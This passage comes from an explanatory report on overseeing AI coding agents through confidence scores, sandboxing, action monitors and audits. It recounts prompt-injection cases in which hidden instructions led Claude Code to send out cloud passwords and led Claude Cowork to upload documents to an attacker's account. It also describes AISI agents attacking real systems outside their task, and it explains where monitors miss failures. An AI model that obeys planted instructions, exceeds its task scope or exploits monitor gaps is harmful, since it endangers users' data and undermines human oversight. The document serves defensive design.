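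The difference came from how informative their confidence was. Given one correct and one wrong answer, Sonnet 5 gave the correct one higher confidence about 68% of the time, compared with 60% for GPT-5.4 and 50% for random guessing. The reported results imply that about 84% of Sonnet 5's unreviewed answers were right, compared with 78% of GPT-5.4's. An employer choosing between two equally accurate agents should therefore prefer the one whose confidence better separates right answers from wrong ones.

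No clinicians reviewed these cases, so the framework used an assumed reviewer accuracy of 90%. Under that assumption, no amount of review could raise reliability above 90%. If tired reviewers did worse, both systems would need more review or might miss the target.

### Leaving less to watch

Limiting what an agent can do reduces the work for both people and monitors. If the programmer gives the agent read-only access to the server, nobody has to watch for deleted remote branches. Anthropic also recommends read-only access for databases, and it provides a ready-made container in which Claude Code can run unattended without asking permission. But an agent with read-only access can't do the whole job, so the programmer has to delete the branches or grant write access for that step.

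Containment can stop failures that a monitor would let through. In an internal exercise, a researcher tricked an Anthropic employee into giving Claude Code instructions that secretly told it to send out the employee's cloud passwords. The agent did so in 24 of 25 attempts. A monitor that checks whether the user wanted the action is unlikely to flag it, because the request came from the user. A sandbox that keeps the passwords out of the agent's reach prevents the leak regardless of who gives the instructions.

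But containment stops helping once the agent has access that it can misuse. Claude Cowork's network filter allowed traffic to Anthropic's service, which the product needs to function. A malicious file contained instructions for the agent to upload the user's documents to that service using an attacker's account, and the filter allowed the upload because the address was approved. The agent can also damage any file it has permission to change.

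AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes a more serious case. The institute had given agents internet access to test their hacking ability, and in a few runs the agents used it against real people and systems outside the task. AISI then tightened its controls on internet access and added real-time monitoring. Limiting access leaves less to monitor, but an agent with enough access to be useful still needs watching.

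### Depending on the monitor

The main objection to this arrangement is that the person now has to trust the monitor about everything it doesn't flag. People in Parasuraman's flight simulator became complacent about automation that consistently caught 87.5% of malfunctions. Auto mode's rate in the tester study was similar, at 89%, and most programmers, like the people in the simulator, have other work to do. Programmers may also never have supervised the agent without a monitor, since *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) lists auto mode as the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan.

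Complacency does less harm when the person was already catching little. Someone who used to refuse 14% of dangerous commands loses little by relying on a monitor that blocks 89%. More is lost when a careful reviewer stops looking, especially for slow failures and misunderstandings that the monitor isn't designed to catch. That reviewer may also be out of practice when an escalation arrives.

The monitor could also get worse without anyone noticing. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that the most capable AI models are becoming harder to monitor.

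### Checking what the monitor let through

A person can test the monitor by reading some of the actions it didn't flag, but a purely random audit finds very little when failures are rare. In the example with 10,000 actions, about 1.7 harmful ones get past both stages. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, an auditor would need to read about 17,500 unflagged actions, which would take 73 hours at fifteen seconds each.

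Auditors can find failures much more efficiently by reading the actions that were hardest for the monitor to classify. The first stage flags about 858 actions and the second clears about 810 of them, including one harmful action. An auditor could read all 810 in under three and a half hours. The other 9,140 or so contain about 0.7 harmful actions, so reading one of them is roughly eighteen times less likely to reveal a failure.

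This kind of audit would show whether the second stage is too lenient, but not what both stages miss. A small random sample of the rest can still catch common mistakes, such as a category of file edits that never reaches the classifier, but finding nothing in that sample is only weak evidence that there are no rare disasters. AISI is similarly cautious about a monitor it built to detect models cheating in tests. It checked the monitor against examples that people had found by hand, but still treats the number of cases the monitor detects as a minimum.

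Some of the sample should be complete runs, because reading isolated actions won't expose a plan that is wrong as a whole. The measured error rates also go out of date. When Kumar and colleagues gave their agent a stronger model for planning and left the alarm unchanged, the false-alarm rate tripled. An employer who updates the agent or the monitor therefore needs to measure the error rates again on a new sample.
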